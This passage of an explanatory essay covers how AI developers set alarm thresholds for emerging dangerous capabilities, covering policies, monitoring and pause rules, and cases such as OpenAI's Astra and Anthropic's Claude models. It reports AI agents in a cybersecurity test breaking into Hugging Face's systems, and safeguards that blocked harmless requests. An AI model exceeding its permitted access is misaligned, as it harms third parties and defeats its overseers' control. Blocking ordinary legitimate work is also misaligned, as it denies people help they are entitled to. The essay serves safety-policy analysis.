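Under this rule, a signal is useful only if it can change the decision. In the single-test example, the chance is 47% after an alarm and 2.4% without one, so the signal matters only when a miss is between about 1.1 and 40 times as bad as a false alarm. The developer should ignore even the alarms if the ratio is below that range, and respond to all 100 capabilities if it is above.

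Most signals are continuous scores, so the developer also has to choose the score that counts as an alarm. Let *g*₁(*t*) be how common a score of *t* is among capabilities that will appear, and *g*₀(*t*) how common it is among the others. Setting *p* equal to the cut-off above gives the best threshold as the score where

*g*₁(*t*)/*g*₀(*t*) = ((1 − π)/π) × (*C*_F/*C*_M).

The score threshold for acting should be higher when few capabilities are likely to appear, and lower when missing one would do more harm. The table below uses 100 capabilities, 10 of which will appear. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 2 for those 10 and 0 for the other 90.

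| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best threshold | True alarms | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 9.2 | 25 |
| 100 | −0.20 | 9.9 | 52 |

A developer who considers a miss 100 times worse than a false alarm should accept more than five false alarms for each true one. The right ratio also differs between capabilities. Failing to detect the ability to help cause a pandemic would be far worse than failing to detect the ability to write convincing spam, so a single threshold would be wrong for at least one of them.

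### Matching the response to the probability

A developer can respond to an alarm in several ways, and the responses that cost less are worthwhile at lower probabilities. The next table uses invented costs for a capability that would do 1,000 units of harm if it arrived and nobody responded. The last column gives the probability above which each response is better than the one in the row before it. Monitoring, which has no earlier response to compare with, is compared with doing nothing.

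| Response | Cost | Harm prevented if the capability arrives | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring of training | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| Added safeguards | 50 | 500 | 13% |
| Delay | 250 | 900 | 50% |

With these numbers, the 10% base rate justifies closer monitoring even before any test. One alarm raises the probability to 47%, which justifies safeguards. A confirmed alarm raises it to 94%, which justifies a delay.

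More testing reduces harm only when the result could change the response. If the second test does not confirm an alarm, the probability falls from 47% to about 9%, and the developer can go back to monitoring. Averaged over both outcomes, using the result to choose the response saves 87 units per alarm, so the second test is worth running if it costs less than that.

OpenAI has disclosed some of the compute and time its precautions required. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. It took these steps because of early evidence about Astra's abilities and an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face's systems.

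When OpenAI's monitoring system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A short pause does little harm compared with a real break-in, so the cost rule also favors stopping first.

### What developers and governments require

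No major developer's public policy appears to commit it to act on signals found before test scores rise above chance. The policies define dangerous levels of ability and describe what the company will do when a model reaches them, or when the company can no longer show that the model hasn't reached them.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, set numerical rules for early warning. It called for a sixfold buffer in scale between a tested model and a dangerous one, and for using 1% of compute on elicitation. The company tested its models every three months. In October 2024, it dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be. Anthropic instead required its evaluators to match the effort expected from attackers and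 to estimate informally how further scaling would change the results.

In 2024, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the first version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). It reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it had relied on rough predictions because its methods could not give confident ones. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the risk small because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said it might need quantitative predictions later.

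The fine-tuning forecasts by Snell and colleagues would not have filled this gap, because their longest lead, 4.3 times in compute, was shorter than the sixfold buffer. Anthropic's 2024 policy also spaced its full assessments by a fourfold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of other improvements. If a signal came only a twofold increase in compute before the ability, both could appear between two assessments. A useful warning has to come early enough to cover both the interval between tests and the time needed to prepare a response.

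The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required models without stronger safeguards to be "sufficiently far away" from the dangerous thresholds. The current version, in force since July 2026, has no numerical safety margin. Anthropic publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, it also analyses that model separately. If it finds that a model used only inside the company could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

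Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. For automating AI research, it suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger milder precautions, but it has not set any such thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) notes that its misalignment analysis is limited by the possibility that relevant abilities change suddenly with scale.

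OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it must also protect against that harm during development. An alarm during training therefore matters most for Critical abilities.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closer to an early-warning rule. It included an "alert threshold", meant to flag that a model might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The threshold therefore depends on the time between tests, but the framework did not tie the alert to any of the below-chance signals described above.

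The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models agree to allow a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation, to run lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life, and to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could manage. They choose the size of the margin themselves, and the code does not require them to use signals that appear before test scores rise above chance. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework explaining how its practices align with the code and with California's law on frontier AI.

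### When a developer cannot rule out a threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI reached this conclusion after a few days of tests and expert assessments, while it was still evaluating the model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

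OpenAI acted before it was sure. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, isolated the environments in which it tested the model, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also arranged for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model. Under the cost rule, "cannot rule out" is a low probability threshold, which suits a case where missing a dangerous capability would be much worse than a few weeks of extra work.

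The alarm was correct. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the host computer. It also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary account. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, it released the model with stronger protections (*Safety overview*, 2026) and restricted access to the most advanced cybersecurity abilities. The system card, the safety document OpenAI publishes with a model, describes Astra as the company's first at the Critical level (OpenAI, 2026).

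OpenAI acted under uncertainty in the Astra case, but the case gives little support to the idea that early warning is possible while test scores are still at chance. The alarm came from strong results on difficult tests, when the model probably already had the ability. Only 25 days passed between the first announcement and the confirmation, and that was the time OpenAI took to become sure, not advance warning before the ability appeared.

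Anthropic has faced similar decisions in biology. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 states that the company released the model with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would give meaningful help with biological weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It concluded "with some uncertainty" that the model did not meet its CB-2 threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. It kept its existing biological safeguards.

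Outside reviewers have questioned how Anthropic sets that second threshold. The group MCNAIR urged the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run larger studies with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Expert teams used the next model, Mythos 5.2, to work on biological problems, and no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that this was below the threshold but asked what score would have crossed it. He doubts that the method would detect a sudden change in advance. Nobody can count the method's misses or false alarms unless the cut-off is fixed beforehand.

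When tests can no longer separate safe models from dangerous ones, a developer can apply a precaution to all of them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold but still published an analysis of the model's potential for sabotage. It had already promised to write one for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Writing an analysis is much less of a burden than delaying a release, so it can be worth doing even if most of the models turn out to be below the threshold.

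### How much precaution is worthwhile?

Supporters of precaution accept many false alarms because some harms would be irreversible. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that companies and governments should slow AI development enough to manage its risks, though he considers stopping it infeasible and undesirable. He proposes laws that would limit how fast AI can advance and require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators working inside companies. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up.

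This kind of precaution means waiting because of the overall speed of progress, without needing an alarm for a particular ability. It avoids the problem of misses but cannot restrict only the models that need it. Sceptics can reasonably object that if a miss is harmful enough to justify acting on every result, including the absence of a signal, the tests no longer affect the decision. Supporters can answer that light precautions, such as monitoring, may be justified at almost any probability of danger, and that tests can be used to decide on more burdensome ones.

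Weak signals can also take effort away from better tests. Anthropic found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods, so it lengthened the interval. It also warned that tests chosen in advance can be too conservative and can miss new risks. If each alarm leads to weeks of expert work, a signal that produces nine false alarms for every eight true ones could leave too little time to investigate the true ones.

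False alarms may also make staff and the public less willing to believe the next warning, even if the signal works as intended. When 53% of alarms are false, three alarms in a row will all be false about 15% of the time, but people can infer little from them about whether the fourth is true. A developer can reduce the damage by publishing the expected share of false alarms beforehand and by describing unconfirmed results as a reason for more testing rather than as evidence of danger.

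Safeguards put in place after an alarm disrupt the work of ordinary users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned the model's safeguards cautiously and acknowledged that they would catch some harmless requests. They were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that two months later the company cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85% while still barring dual-use work such as virology. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defending computer systems. These errors concern individual requests rather than whether a capability will arrive, but a false early warning could lead a developer to impose the same restrictions for no benefit.

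Delay is also disputed because one company's pause does not stop its competitors. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore commits to delaying highly capable models only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases. If that argument is right, a delay prevents less harm, so the cost rule requires a higher probability to justify one. The argument applies less to monitoring and safeguards, which a company can adopt without falling far behind.

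How much evidence a developer needs also depends on whether it can reverse the decision. Anthropic could loosen Fable 5's biology safeguards once it saw how many harmless requests they blocked, so the excessive blocking lasted about two months. A developer can't recall published model weights, so a weak warning sign can justify holding back an open release even when it would justify only closer monitoring of a closed one.
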